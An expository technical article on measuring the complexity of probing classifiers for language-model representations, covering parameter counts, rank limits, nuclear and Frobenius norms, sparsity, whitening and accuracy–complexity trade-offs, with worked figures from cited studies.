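# Measuring Probe Complexity and Accuracy–Complexity Pareto Frontiers

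## What a probe measures and why its complexity matters

Probing is a method for studying what the internal states of a neural network reveal about its inputs. A language model turns each word it reads into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called a vector or representation, and recomputes it at every layer. To probe the model, researchers freeze it, meaning they stop training it, and collect its vectors for a large body of text. They then train a separate and usually much smaller model, the probe, to predict some property of each word from its vector, such as whether the word is a noun. Probing had become one of the main ways of analysing language models by the time Belinkov reviewed it in *Probing Classifiers* (2021).

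A probe may be accurate because the representation encodes the property, or because the probe is flexible enough to compute the property from input information that the network merely passed along. Accuracy alone does not distinguish the two cases. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, likened probes to craftspeople, whose work depends on their skill as well as their materials. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still treats probe complexity as a confounding factor. It advises researchers to prefer simple probes where they can and to compare results with those from random representations.

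### Probes and their scores

Let h be a representation with d coordinates and let t be a label. A linear probe computes

p(t | h) = softmax(Wh),

where W is a matrix with one row for each label and one column for each coordinate of h. The product Wh gives every label a score. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides them by their sum, so that they become probabilities. Many versions also add a constant to each score. All a linear probe can do, then, is weigh the coordinates and add them up.

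A multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer computes softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)). W₁ maps h to a set of hidden units, g replaces every negative value with zero, and W₂ turns the result into label scores. The function g allows the effect of one coordinate of h to depend on the value of another; without it, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix and the probe would be linear. The number of hidden units is the probe's hidden width, and experimenters can add more hidden layers.

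Accuracy is the share of held-out words for which the true label gets the highest probability. Cross-entropy loss, which training minimises, also depends on the probe's confidence, so two probes with the same accuracy can have quite different losses. The loss is the average of −log₂ p(t | h) over the true labels. A true label with probability 1/2 has a loss of one bit, and one with probability 1/8 has a loss of three.

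### The recurring representations and tasks

Most work on probe complexity uses the same few representations, which differ mainly in whether they depend on context. The word *run* is one word type, but each occurrence in a text is a separate token, and only a contextual representation gives different tokens of *run* different vectors.

- ELMo is a recurrent language model from 2018 with two contextual layers, ELMo1 and ELMo2, above a layer 0 that builds each word's vector from its spelling.
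- BERT is a pretrained transformer whose vector for a word depends on the whole sentence; ALBERT and RoBERTa are close relatives.
- fastText supplies one pretrained vector for each word type, whatever the sentence.
- A one-hot vector has a 1 in the place reserved for its word type and 0 everywhere else, so it carries the word's identity and nothing more.
- A random representation gives each word type a fixed vector of random numbers.

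The tasks come from grammar. In part-of-speech labelling, the probe labels a single token with its part of speech, such as verb for *run* in "they run" and noun for *run* in "a long run". The other tasks rest on dependency grammar, which links each word by an arc to its head, the word it depends on. In dependency-arc labelling, the probe takes the vectors of two linked words and predicts their relation, such as subject or direct object. Dependency parsing is harder because the probe has to find every word's head and so recover the tree for the whole sentence. Hewitt and Liang used a variant, dependency edge prediction, in which the predicted heads need not form a tree.

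### The case against accuracy alone

Hewitt and Liang compressed the objection to accuracy into a single sentence. Spelled out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The representation loses nothing, so no two different inputs share a vector.
2. The probe family includes functions intricate enough to recover the input from the vector and then perform the task.
3. The training set is large enough for training to find such a function.
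4. Therefore the best probe is as accurate as the input permits, and its accuracy describes the input and not the representation.

The claim that nothing is lost once rested on a counting argument. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence for two sentences to share a vector. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) now proves the claim for decoder-only transformers, the design behind GPT-style models. The distance between the vectors of two prompts is a very smooth function of the model's parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameter settings that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. For any two prompts, the researchers found settings that give them different vectors, which rules out the first case. They also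 showed that gradient descent does not move a model into the set where the distance is zero. When they compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts, they found no pair with the same vector.

The theorem does not cover ELMo or BERT, so for those models we have to rely on the counting argument. Different vectors can also be very close together. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was only 0.001 apart, and a probe needs sharp boundaries to separate vectors that close. Representations such as fastText lose the context, so the argument predicts a tie among contextual representations but not between BERT and fastText.

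The argument's assumption about expressiveness is reasonable, since an MLP with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if it has enough hidden units. Its assumption about data is weaker, because Hewitt and Liang trained on 39,832 sentences, far too few to teach a probe to reconstruct arbitrary sentences from vectors. The argument therefore describes a limit, and in practice it matters how close ordinary probes come to it.

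For part-of-speech labelling, Hewitt and Liang ran a recurrent network with random weights over ELMo's layer 0 and compared the result with ELMo1. A linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on the untrained network and 97.2% on ELMo1. A larger probe, an MLP, reached 97.1% and 97.3%, narrowing the gap from 0.9 percentage points to 0.2. On ELMo2 the MLP reached 97.0%, slightly less than on the untrained network. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) starts from the complaint that accuracy does not substantially favour pretrained representations over random ones.

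### The reply: use the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes. They took what a representation R encodes about a property T to be the mutual information between them,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before one sees the representation and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, because the true distribution p is unknown. But any probe q gives a bound on it:

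H(T | R) = H_q(T | R) − KL(p ‖ q).

The term H_q(T | R) is the probe's cross-entropy. The KL divergence, averaged here over representations, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. Cross-entropy therefore overstates the remaining uncertainty, which makes the estimate of mutual information too low. A better probe reduces this error, which implies that one should use the best probe available, however large. On this account, there is no difference between a representation encoding the structure and a probe learning the task from it.

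If mutual information is the right target, the reasoning is sound. The same paper, however, shows why it is an odd target. Processing cannot add information about T, and if BERT maps different sentences S to different vectors, one can undo the mapping. Hence

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S).

The two ends are equal, so BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues accepted that a perfect probe therefore yields insight into the language but none into the representation. Their argument proves the earlier objection to accuracy.

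The probes that Pimentel and colleagues trained were far from perfect. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLPs and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. In Turkish, the uncertainty about the part of speech was 3.03 bits. The best probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of it, and the best probe on fastText left 0.23. The true value for BERT cannot be higher than the one for fastText, because under the paper's assumptions a BERT vector determines the word type, which determines the fastText vector. The BERT probe failed to learn that function from about 38,000 training tokens. So even a search for the strongest probe partly measured how hard the information was to extract. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged this and called for a rigorous account of "ease of extraction".

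They noted one possible earlier attempt, *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), which limits the predictor. It defines V-information by replacing the ideal predictor with the best one in a chosen family V. In its example, an intercepted encrypted message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans but is useless to anyone who cannot decrypt it. Decrypting the message creates *usable* information, even though it adds none in the classical sense. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, later limited the data instead. They conceded that pretrained representations would be pointless with unlimited data and computation, and proposed a version of mutual information that depends on how many examples the probe has seen. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity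 of learning low-loss predictors*, likewise object that mutual information ignores how many samples and how much computation a predictor needs. Each of these approaches makes the representation matter again, but requires choosing which probes or how much data to allow.

The same problem arises in causal abstraction, a method that maps a network's internal states to the variables of a simple algorithm and intervenes on both to test whether they behave alike. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. In its experiments, randomly initialised language models perfectly matched an algorithm for a task they could not perform.

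### The case against simplicity alone

If large probes blur the differences between representations, one remedy is to allow only small ones, and this is still common practice. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), a study of language and vision-language models, uses linear probes because non-linear ones might solve the task on their own. In its preliminary tests, non-linear probes raised overall accuracy but led to the same conclusions about which model did better and how accuracy rose and fell across layers.

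Simplicity alone, though, is a poor criterion for comparing representations, as *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) showed with linear probes. The simplest probe ignores h and gives every word the same probabilities, so it does equally badly on every representation. A slightly more complex probe can use little beyond the word's identity. In part-of-speech labelling, identity is the best single clue, and a dictionary lookup based on the training labels already gets 86% of English test words right. One-hot vectors supply the identity directly, while a probe on BERT must recover it from a vector that mixes it with much else. Under a tight complexity limit, one-hot vectors therefore beat BERT, and anyone who scored by simplicity alone would have to conclude that they encode more grammar.

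Part of the one-hot advantage may come from complexity that the measure doesn't count. The vectors that the paper calls one-hot start as random numbers and are trained with the probe, while all the other representations stay fixed. Training can therefore encode grammatical information in these vectors, and a complexity measure based only on W misses it.

Very simple probes can also miss information that a network represents. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from OthelloGPT, a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes were only 62–75% accurate when researchers labelled the discs black or white, but 99% accurate when they labelled the same discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Other features, such as the days of the week, lie on a circle in some models rather than along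 a line, so a failed linear probe is weak evidence that a property is absent. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) accordingly shifts the debate from whether to allow non-linear probes to which non-linear families are principled. Even a successful probe, whatever its size, does not show that the network uses the property to produce its output.

### What a complexity measure can be a measure of

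Reporting accuracy together with complexity avoids both problems, but it requires a definition of complexity, and there are many. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues use two distinctions to classify these definitions.

A complexity measure may describe a whole probe family or one trained probe. These can differ, because a complex family, such as MLPs with 1,000 hidden units, also contains simple functions, and training may find one of them. A measure may also concern capacity, meaning which functions the family can represent, or bias, meaning which of them training tends to find. The rank of W is the number of independent directions of h that a linear probe uses. Limiting it to 10 reduces capacity by excluding every function that needs more. The nuclear norm is the sum of W's singular values, which measure how strongly W acts along each of those directions. Penalizing it excludes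 no functions but biases training toward those with a smaller norm.

The paper places rank, nuclear norm and the two memorisation measures in this scheme. The remaining entries below follow from how each measure works.

| Measure | What it describes | Capacity or bias |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count, hidden width | Family | Capacity |
| Limit on rank | Family | Capacity |
| Norm of the weights, including nuclear norm | Trained probe | Bias |
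| Selectivity (accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on random labels, one per word type) | Family with given training settings | Capacity to memorise word types |
| Label-shuffled complexity (training accuracy after labels are shuffled among tokens) | Family with given training settings | Capacity to memorise tokens |
| Codelength, variational code (bits for the probe's weights plus bits for the labels) | Trained probe | Bias, set by the assumed distribution over weights |
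| Codelength, online code (bits for labels sent in blocks, each predicted from earlier blocks) | Family with its training procedure | Bias |
| Training-set size needed for a given loss | Family with its training procedure | Bias |

These categories partly overlap. Measuring memorisation requires training a probe on random labels, and a probe that could represent those labels may still fail to learn them within the allotted training. The result is therefore a lower bound on capacity and partly reflects bias. Codelength and training-set size also depend on capacity, because training cannot find a function that the probe family does not contain.

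## Counting size: parameters, hidden width and rank

The most direct way to measure a probe's complexity is to count the weights that training adjusts. Take a property with K classes and a representation with d coordinates, and leave out the constants that many probes add to their scores. The counts are then:

- Kd for a linear probe, one weight for each pair of class and coordinate;
- w(d + K) for an MLP with one hidden layer of width w, with wd weights in W₁ and Kw in W₂;
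- r(d + K) for a linear probe factored to rank r.

To factor a linear probe, experimenters write its K × d matrix W as a product UV, where U is K × r and V is r × d. V reduces the representation to r numbers, and U computes all K scores from those numbers. Training adjusts only U and V, so the rank of W cannot exceed r. Gradient descent cannot lower rank directly, because rank takes only integer values and so provides no useful gradient. Experimenters therefore either train a separate probe for each value of r they want to test or penalize a continuous substitute for rank, such as the nuclear norm.

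### A worked count

Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiments used K = 45 and ELMo vectors with 1,024 coordinates. The weight counts below come from the formulas, and the accuracies are those they measured on ELMo1.

| Probe | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, full matrix | 46,080 | 97.2% |
| MLP, width 1,000 | 1,069,000 | 97.3% |
| MLP, width 10 | 10,690 | 97.2% |
| Linear, rank 10 | 10,690 | 97.0% |

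Removing 99% of the MLP's weights lowered its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes with hundreds of hidden units, which were common at the time, had far more parameters than they needed.

The table also shows that a raw count is a poor guide to what a probe can compute. The narrow MLP is non-linear, but it has less than a quarter as many weights as the full linear probe and exactly as many as the rank-10 linear probe. It differs from the rank-10 probe only in the function g, which has no weights, yet it is more flexible. If the MLP adds large enough constants to its hidden units, they all stay positive, so g leaves them unchanged and the MLP can copy any rank-10 linear probe on a bounded set of vectors. It can also compute many functions that no linear probe can, and in practice the two memorise random labels to very different degrees.

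### Weights that do no work

Some of the weights in a factored probe are redundant. Take any invertible matrix M with r rows and r columns. Replacing U with UM and V with M⁻¹V changes the weights but leaves their product, and so every prediction, as it was. M has r² entries, so the probe has r² fewer degrees of freedom than weights:

r(d + K) − r² = r(d + K − r).

At rank 10 the correction is small, from 10,690 to 10,590. At rank 45 it matters, because the factored probe has 48,105 weights, more than the 46,080 of the full matrix, although both can represent exactly the same functions. The corrected formula gives 46,080 for both. With these values of K and d, factoring saves weights only up to rank 43.

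Hewitt and Liang's default settings give a more extreme example. They listed the default rank of their linear probes as 1,000, but noted that the number of outputs also limits the rank. A part-of-speech probe written as a product of two matrices with an inner dimension of 1,000 would have 1,069,000 weights, as many as the wide MLP, but it would still be a linear probe of rank 45 at most.

Softmax creates another redundancy. Adding the same vector to every row of W changes all the scores for a given word by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. This makes 1,024 of the full linear probe's 46,080 weights redundant.

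### From a parameter budget to a width

Some researchers work in the opposite direction: they set a parameter budget and derive the width from it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used probes to simulate auditors who examine an AI model, and let the number of parameters stand for the auditor's computing power. Their probes had three hidden layers of equal width w. Counting the added constants this time, a probe with d_in inputs has

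P(w) = 2w² + (d_in + 4)w + 1

parameters. The first layer contributes d_in·w weights and w constants, the next two contribute w² weights and w constants each, and the output contributes w weights and one constant. For a budget p, a small program solves the quadratic equation and picks the whole number w, at least 1, that brings P(w) closest to p.

In one of their tasks, the probe estimated how differently a classifier treats two groups, using the classifier's responses to a set of queries. The probe's input listed the queries and the distances between every pair of them, so it grew from 26 numbers for 4 queries to 5,450 for 100. The same budgets then produced very different probes:

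| Budget | Width and actual parameters, 4 queries | Width and actual parameters, 100 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 (501) | 1 (5,457) |
| 2,000 | 25 (2,001) | 1 (5,457) |
| 10,000 | 64 (10,113) | 2 (10,917) |
| 50,000 | 151 (50,133) | 9 (49,249) |
| 200,000 | 309 (200,233) | 36 (198,937) |

With 100 queries, the two smallest budgets lead to the same architecture, which exceeds the smaller budget more than tenfold and passes all its information about the classifier through a single hidden unit. Goyal and colleagues flag these cases as degenerate. They found that larger probes helped when there were many queries, and part of that gain may come from widening this bottleneck.

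The same difficulty arises when comparing representations whose vectors differ in length. An experimenter can hold either the hidden width or the parameter count constant across them, but not both. With 45 classes and one hidden layer, about 10,700 weights are enough for 10 hidden units on ELMo's 1,024-dimensional vectors, but for 13 on BERT-base's 768-dimensional ones. One-hot vectors are the extreme case. For a vocabulary of 50,000 word types, a linear probe on true one-hot vectors needs 2.25 million weights, although it only looks up each word in a table.

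### Where the rank axis runs out

Rank is less sensitive to the length of the vectors, but it cannot exceed K, the number of rows in W, however many coordinates the representation has. The redundancy in softmax lowers the useful limit to K − 1. Subtracting the average row from every row leaves the probabilities unchanged and makes the rows sum to zero, so at most K − 1 of them can be independent.

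A linear probe for 45 parts of speech has 44 useful ranks above zero. For a binary property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, there is only one, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two rows of W, which is a single direction. A rank-1 probe can therefore do everything that a linear probe can. A plot of accuracy against rank would have only two points, and the one at rank 0 would be uninformative because the probe ignores the representation there.

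Rank can take a wider range of values in tasks that compare pairs of words, because the matrix there need not have one row per class. The best-known experiment on probe rank uses such a task.

### The structural-probe experiment

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether the geometry of a model's vectors reflects whole dependency trees. The distance between two words in a tree is the number of arcs on the path between them. In "the dog barked", *the* depends on *dog* and *dog* on *barked*, so *the* and *barked* are two arcs apart. The structural probe is a matrix B with k rows and d columns, and it predicts the distance between words i and j as

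‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²,

the squared length of the difference between their vectors after B has transformed them. Training minimises the absolute gap between predicted and true distances over all pairs of words in a sentence, and divides each sentence's total by the square of its length so that long sentences do not dominate.

Hewitt and Manning turned the predicted distances into a tree by taking the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words with the smallest total distance. They scored it by the share of true arcs it recovered, ignoring direction. With k equal to d, so that B could have full rank, the probe recovered 77.0% of arcs from ELMo1, 79.8% from layer 7 of BERT-base and 82.5% from layer 15 of BERT-large. Linking each word to the next gave 48.9%. ELMo's layer 0, which has no context, gave 26.8%, and a recurrent network with random weights on top of that layer gave 59.8%.

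They then trained probes with different values of k. Accuracy stopped improving once k reached 64 or 128, and the three models needed roughly the same rank. Hewitt and Manning noted this as a curiosity but did not explain it. For vectors with 1,024 coordinates, a probe with k = 64 has 65,536 weights, one-sixteenth of the 1,048,576 in the full matrix. That ratio overstates the difference in size, because rotating the output of B doesn't change any distances. Without this redundancy, the rank-64 probe has 63,520 degrees of freedom and the full one has 524,800, about eight times as many.

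Pimentel and colleagues later pointed out that the rank experiment lacked important baselines, especially one-hot vectors. The omission probably matters less here than in part-of-speech labelling, which depends heavily on word identity. ELMo's layer 0, which like one-hot vectors carries no information about word order or context, fell well short of the word-to-next-word baseline.

The plateau is also specific to one way of training the probe. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared the structural probe with a parser that had the same parameters but a different training loss. On English, the parser recovered 11.1 percentage points more of the arcs. Probes with the same rank and parameter count can therefore differ in accuracy, even on the same representation.

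A rank of 64 has since become a convention. Two studies of syntax in large language models, *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) and *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026), both use it and follow Hewitt and Manning's design. But the original plateau came from ELMo and BERT vectors with 768 or 1,024 coordinates, and it may occur at a different rank for other models.

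### Rank as a property of the representation

Hewitt and Manning interpret a larger k in two ways, as a more expressive probe and as a larger share of the representation devoted to syntax. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, tried to isolate the second. They projected each vector onto r dimensions and trained an MLP on the result, so that a failure would more likely be due to information missing from the r dimensions than to a weak classifier. This design also removes the limit of K on the rank, since the projection can have any rank up to d, even for a binary property.

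They tried every rank r from 1 to 32, then larger powers of two, and recorded the smallest that came within five percentage points of the best accuracy for that layer. Across the layers of ELMo and BERT they tested, part-of-speech labelling needed 4 to 10 dimensions, dependency-arc labelling 3 to 6, and predicting a word's head 11 to 21. When they gave each word type a random part of speech instead, most layers needed 128 or 256 dimensions, so the low figures for real grammar are not just a side effect of the vectors occupying few dimensions.

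However, this does not fully separate rank from flexibility. The MLP's hidden layer was the same size as its input, so a smaller projection apparently also meant a smaller MLP. The five-point tolerance is also generous, given that the linear and MLP probes in Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiments differed by only a few tenths of a point. Each layer is compared only with its own best accuracy, so a low rank does not indicate a good representation. BERT's layer 0 needed only 4 dimensions but had an accuracy of 81%, while layer 8 needed 7 and reached 88%.

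### Training at low rank and truncating to low rank

Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, give a good reason not to take the shortcut of training one full-rank probe and counting the directions its matrix uses. They studied lenses, which resemble linear probes but need no labels. A lens takes a vector from the middle of a language model, applies a trained matrix, and passes the result through the model's own output layer to predict the model's final distribution over next words.

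They wrote the matrix as the identity plus a rank-r correction, which is the product of two matrices. For vectors with d coordinates, the correction has 2dr weights, compared with d² for an unrestricted one. In GPT-2 Small, where d is 768, a rank-64 correction has 16.7% as many weights as the full matrix. A rank-384 correction has as many weights as the full matrix but only half its rank.

They measured error by the KL divergence from the model's own distribution. At the final layer, a lens trained at rank 64 had an error within 7% of the full-rank lens's. They also truncated the trained full-rank lens's correction to rank 64, keeping the 64 directions along which it acted most strongly, and this raised the error by 54%. Projecting the correction onto 64 random dimensions raised the error more than tenfold.

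The full-rank correction was far from low rank. Its numerical rank stayed near 768 throughout training, and its best rank-64 approximation captured only 59% of its energy (the sum of its squared singular values). Someone counting the directions in that matrix would have concluded that the task needed hundreds, although 64 were nearly enough.

Pettyjohn and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the training objective, which many different matrices satisfy about equally well. A lens has to be right only for vectors that the model produces, and only about differences that affect the output distribution. Unrestricted training produces a high-rank matrix because nothing discourages high rank, while training at rank 64 finds a different solution that the truncated matrix does not contain. Measuring how accuracy depends on rank therefore requires training a separate probe at each rank.

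The rank a lens needs also varies with depth. The rank-64 lens's top prediction matched that of the full-rank lens 88.8% of the time at the final layer, but only 56.7% at the first. Averaged over all 12 layers, the rank-64 lenses had about 10% more error than the full-rank ones. Increasing the rank brought diminishing returns. Rank 384 did slightly better than the full matrix, but the difference was smaller than the spread among full-rank lenses trained from different random seeds.

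### When the coordinates can change

A network's hidden coordinates are partly arbitrary. Rotating or stretching all the vectors in its final layer does not change its behaviour if the output weights are adjusted to compensate. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* proves a converse. Suppose two networks give identical output scores for every input, their final hidden vectors have the same dimension and span the whole space, and their output matrices have full rank. Then an invertible linear map turns one network's final vectors into the other's. If the output layer also adds constants, the map may include a shift, making it affine.

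The paper therefore requires a probe family to be closed under such maps. If the family contains a probe f, it must also contain the probe that applies an invertible affine map g and then f. Every probe then has a counterpart in the new coordinates that gives each input the same score. Without closure, a property could seem easy to extract in one coordinate system and hard in another, even though the network carries the same information in both.

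Limits on rank and hidden width pass this test. A linear change of coordinates multiplies W by an invertible matrix, which leaves its rank unchanged, and an MLP can absorb the change into W₁ without new hidden units. The added constants absorb shifts. The norm of W generally changes, and so does the number of individual coordinates that a probe uses. In an experiment by Hernandez and Andreas, ten directions were enough for part-of-speech labelling, but when they removed coordinates one by one, the probe needed more than half of the coordinates to stay within five points of the best accuracy. Rotating the vectors so that those ten directions became coordinate axes would reduce the number of coordinates needed to ten.

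*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* adds a second requirement to define what makes a probe shallow. The scoring functions must form a finite-dimensional linear space, which means that any weighted sum of two functions in the family is also in the family, and that a fixed number of coefficients is enough to describe each function. Together, the two requirements leave only polynomials up to some fixed degree, with linear probes as degree 1. MLPs of a fixed width are excluded because the sum of two may need twice as many hidden units. Linear probes of rank 10 or less are excluded because the sum of two can have rank 20. The theorem excludes both families because of how it defines shallowness, not because they depend on the choice of coordinates.

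The number of coefficients in a polynomial probe grows quickly with its degree. With K classes and d coordinates, a probe of degree ℓ has K times C(d + ℓ, ℓ) coefficients, where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. For 45 classes and 1,024 coordinates, that is 46,125 at degree 1, including the constants, and about 23.7 million at degree 2. The paper therefore also considers a low-rank version, which builds the highest-degree part of the score from a limited number of products of linear functions. Changing coordinates does not change the number of products.

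In one experiment, the researchers tried to predict whether a subject and a verb agree in number, which depends on the product of two features. They applied 30 linear probes to each of the two words in Pythia-410m, a small open language model, and trained a second probe on the resulting 60 scores. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen agreeing pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-agreeing pair. A linear second probe reached 0.755, a full quadratic with 1,891 coefficients reached 0.872, and a quadratic limited to a single product reached 0.955. The full quadratic can represent every function that the restricted one can, but it overfitted, with an AUROC of at least 0.995 on the training data.

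## Penalising size: norms and sparsity

Norms vary continuously, unlike rank, so they can distinguish probes of the same rank. Let σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … be the singular values of W.

- The nuclear norm, their sum, is written ‖W‖∗ = σ₁ + σ₂ + ….
- The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares: ‖W‖_F = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …). It also equals the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. Weight decay, a standard technique in training neural networks, penalises the square of this norm.
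- Sparsity concerns how many coordinates of h the probe uses, which is the number of columns of W that contain a non-zero weight. Like rank, this is a whole number, so for a probe with a single weight vector, experimenters often penalise the ℓ1 norm instead, the sum of the absolute weights.

A matrix with singular values 3 and 4 has a Frobenius norm of 5 and a nuclear norm of 7. For a matrix whose only non-zero singular value is 5, both norms are 5. Weight decay penalises these two matrices equally, while a nuclear-norm penalty favours the second, which acts along a single direction. Recht, Fazel and Parrilo (2007) note in *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization* that the nuclear norm of any matrix of rank r lies between its Frobenius norm and √r times that norm.

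### Sweeping the penalty

To limit the norm, experimenters add it to the training loss with a weight λ ≥ 0:

−Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | hᵢ) + λ‖W‖∗.

Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes in this way for each combination of language, representation and task, with λ ranging from 2⁻¹⁰ to 8 on a logarithmic scale, plus λ = 0. Each trained probe is one point on a plot of accuracy (vertical axis) against norm (horizontal axis). The trained probe's norm is the measure of complexity, and λ is used only to vary it.

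A short argument shows why turning the dial traces a curve. Let λ₂ be larger than λ₁, and let L₁, N₁ and L₂, N₂ be the training loss and norm of the best matrix for each. Each matrix is optimal for its own λ, so

L₁ + λ₁N₁ ≤ L₂ + λ₁N₂ and L₂ + λ₂N₂ ≤ L₁ + λ₂N₁.

Adding these gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(N₂ − N₁) ≤ 0. Increasing λ therefore never raises the norm, and by the first inequality it never lowers the training loss. Each solution also has the lowest training loss among matrices whose norm is no larger than its own. When λ is large enough, the solution is W = 0, and the probe's output does not depend on the representation.

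Accuracy on held-out words has no such guarantee, although Pimentel and colleagues expected any penalty to lower it, because their linear probes had few features and plenty of training data. Dividing all the weights and any added constants by 100 divides the norm by 100 and makes the probe less confident, but it doesn't change the order of the label scores, so accuracy stays the same. A freely chosen W could therefore reach the highest accuracy at a norm arbitrarily close to zero. This means that a plot of accuracy against norm is informative only for probes trained on the penalised loss, and the norm partly measures their confidence.

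Values of λ are hard to compare across papers. Pimentel and colleagues sum the loss over examples, whereas Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, average it. With N examples, a penalty weight of α used with the averaged loss is equivalent to a weight of Nα used with the summed loss.

### In what sense the nuclear norm replaces rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values, and the nuclear norm is their sum. If no singular value exceeds 1, the nuclear norm is therefore at most the rank. The nuclear norm is also convex, so any local minimum is a global one, which makes it comparatively easy to minimise. Researchers call it the tightest convex relaxation of rank because, on the set of matrices whose singular values are at most 1, it is the largest convex function that never exceeds rank.

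The tightest convex relaxation of rank depends on the limit on the singular values. If they can be as large as M, the relaxation is ‖W‖∗/M, as Recht and colleagues explain. With no limit, it is zero, because a convex function bounded above everywhere must be constant, and that constant can't exceed 0, the rank of the zero matrix. Norm and rank can therefore order probes differently. A probe with one singular value of 10 and 43 of 0.1 has rank 44 and a nuclear norm of 14.3, while a probe with just two nonzero singular values, both 10, has rank 2 and a nuclear norm of 20.

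A nuclear-norm penalty tends to lower rank. Reducing a singular value by a small amount lowers the penalty by λ times that amount, however small the value already is, so the penalty can push weak directions all the way to zero. Under weight decay, the same reduction lowers the penalty by less as the singular value shrinks, so weak directions tend to remain. Recht and colleagues proved that minimising the nuclear norm finds the lowest-rank solution to certain systems of linear equations, including some random ones with high probability. Their theorem does not cover a probe trained with cross-entropy on a network's vectors, so the penalty may miss the lowest-rank probe that reaches a given accuracy.

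A rank limit reduces a probe's capacity, whereas a penalty only biases training towards some matrices over others. For a fixed λ, the penalty on a given matrix stays the same while the summed loss grows with the number of examples, so with enough data training can still select a matrix of high rank and high norm. A limit of rank 10 excludes every matrix of higher rank, however much data there is.

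### A change of coordinates

Norms and sparsity, unlike rank, depend on the choice of coordinates. If an invertible matrix A turns every vector h into Ah, the probe WA⁻¹ gives every word the same scores that W gave on the original vectors, because WA⁻¹Ah = Wh, but its norm and sparsity can differ from those of W.

The table shows what happens to each measure for a probe with two labels and three coordinates. The probe's first score is 3 times the first coordinate, and its second score is 4 times the second coordinate.

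| Change to the vectors | Rank | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm | Coordinates used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Multiply everything by 10 (A = 10I) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2 |
| Multiply the first coordinate by 3 | 2 | 4.12 | 5 | 2 |
| Rotate the second and third coordinates by 45° | 2 | 5 | 7 | 3 |

Recht and colleagues explain that the nuclear norm, unlike rank, depends on how one measures lengths and angles among the vectors. Rescaling the coordinates preserves sparsity, but rotating them can change it. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reports an experiment that found the same contrast for quadratic probes. After a change of coordinates, full quadratics with adjusted coefficients reproduced the original scores to machine precision, but probes restricted to a few products of coordinates did not.

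Units also affect training. If the vectors are ten times as long, a nuclear-norm penalty of λ acts like a penalty of λ/10 on the original vectors, and weight decay of λ acts like λ/100. A complete sweep over λ would produce the same curve with every norm a tenth as large, so the representation would look ten times simpler to probe.

The problem is worse for the trainable vectors that Pimentel and colleagues call one-hot, because training can enlarge the vectors and shrink the weights, which reduces the penalty without lowering accuracy. It is unclear how far this happened, but the possibility makes norms for these vectors hard to compare with norms for fixed ones.

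### Scaling and whitening

Dividing all the vectors by their root-mean-square length removes a common factor such as 10. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation also removes factors that differ between coordinates. Neither handles a matrix A that mixes coordinates while stretching them. Whitening does:

h̃ = Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ),

where μ is the mean of the vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix. The whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Whitening h and whitening Ah give vectors that differ at most by a rotation or reflection, which changes neither norm.

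Apart from added constants, a probe W on the original vectors corresponds to WΣ^(1/2) on the whitened ones. The squared Frobenius norm of WΣ^(1/2) is the trace of WΣWᵀ, which is the total variance of the label scores. The nuclear norm of WΣ^(1/2) is the sum of the standard deviations of the scores along their principal axes. Both norms depend only on the scores, not on the choice of coordinates. To compare norms across representations, one should therefore whiten each representation on its training data and penalise the probe trained on the whitened vectors. Sparsity still depends on the choice of coordinates after whitening, because rotating the whitened vectors can change how many coordinates the probe uses.

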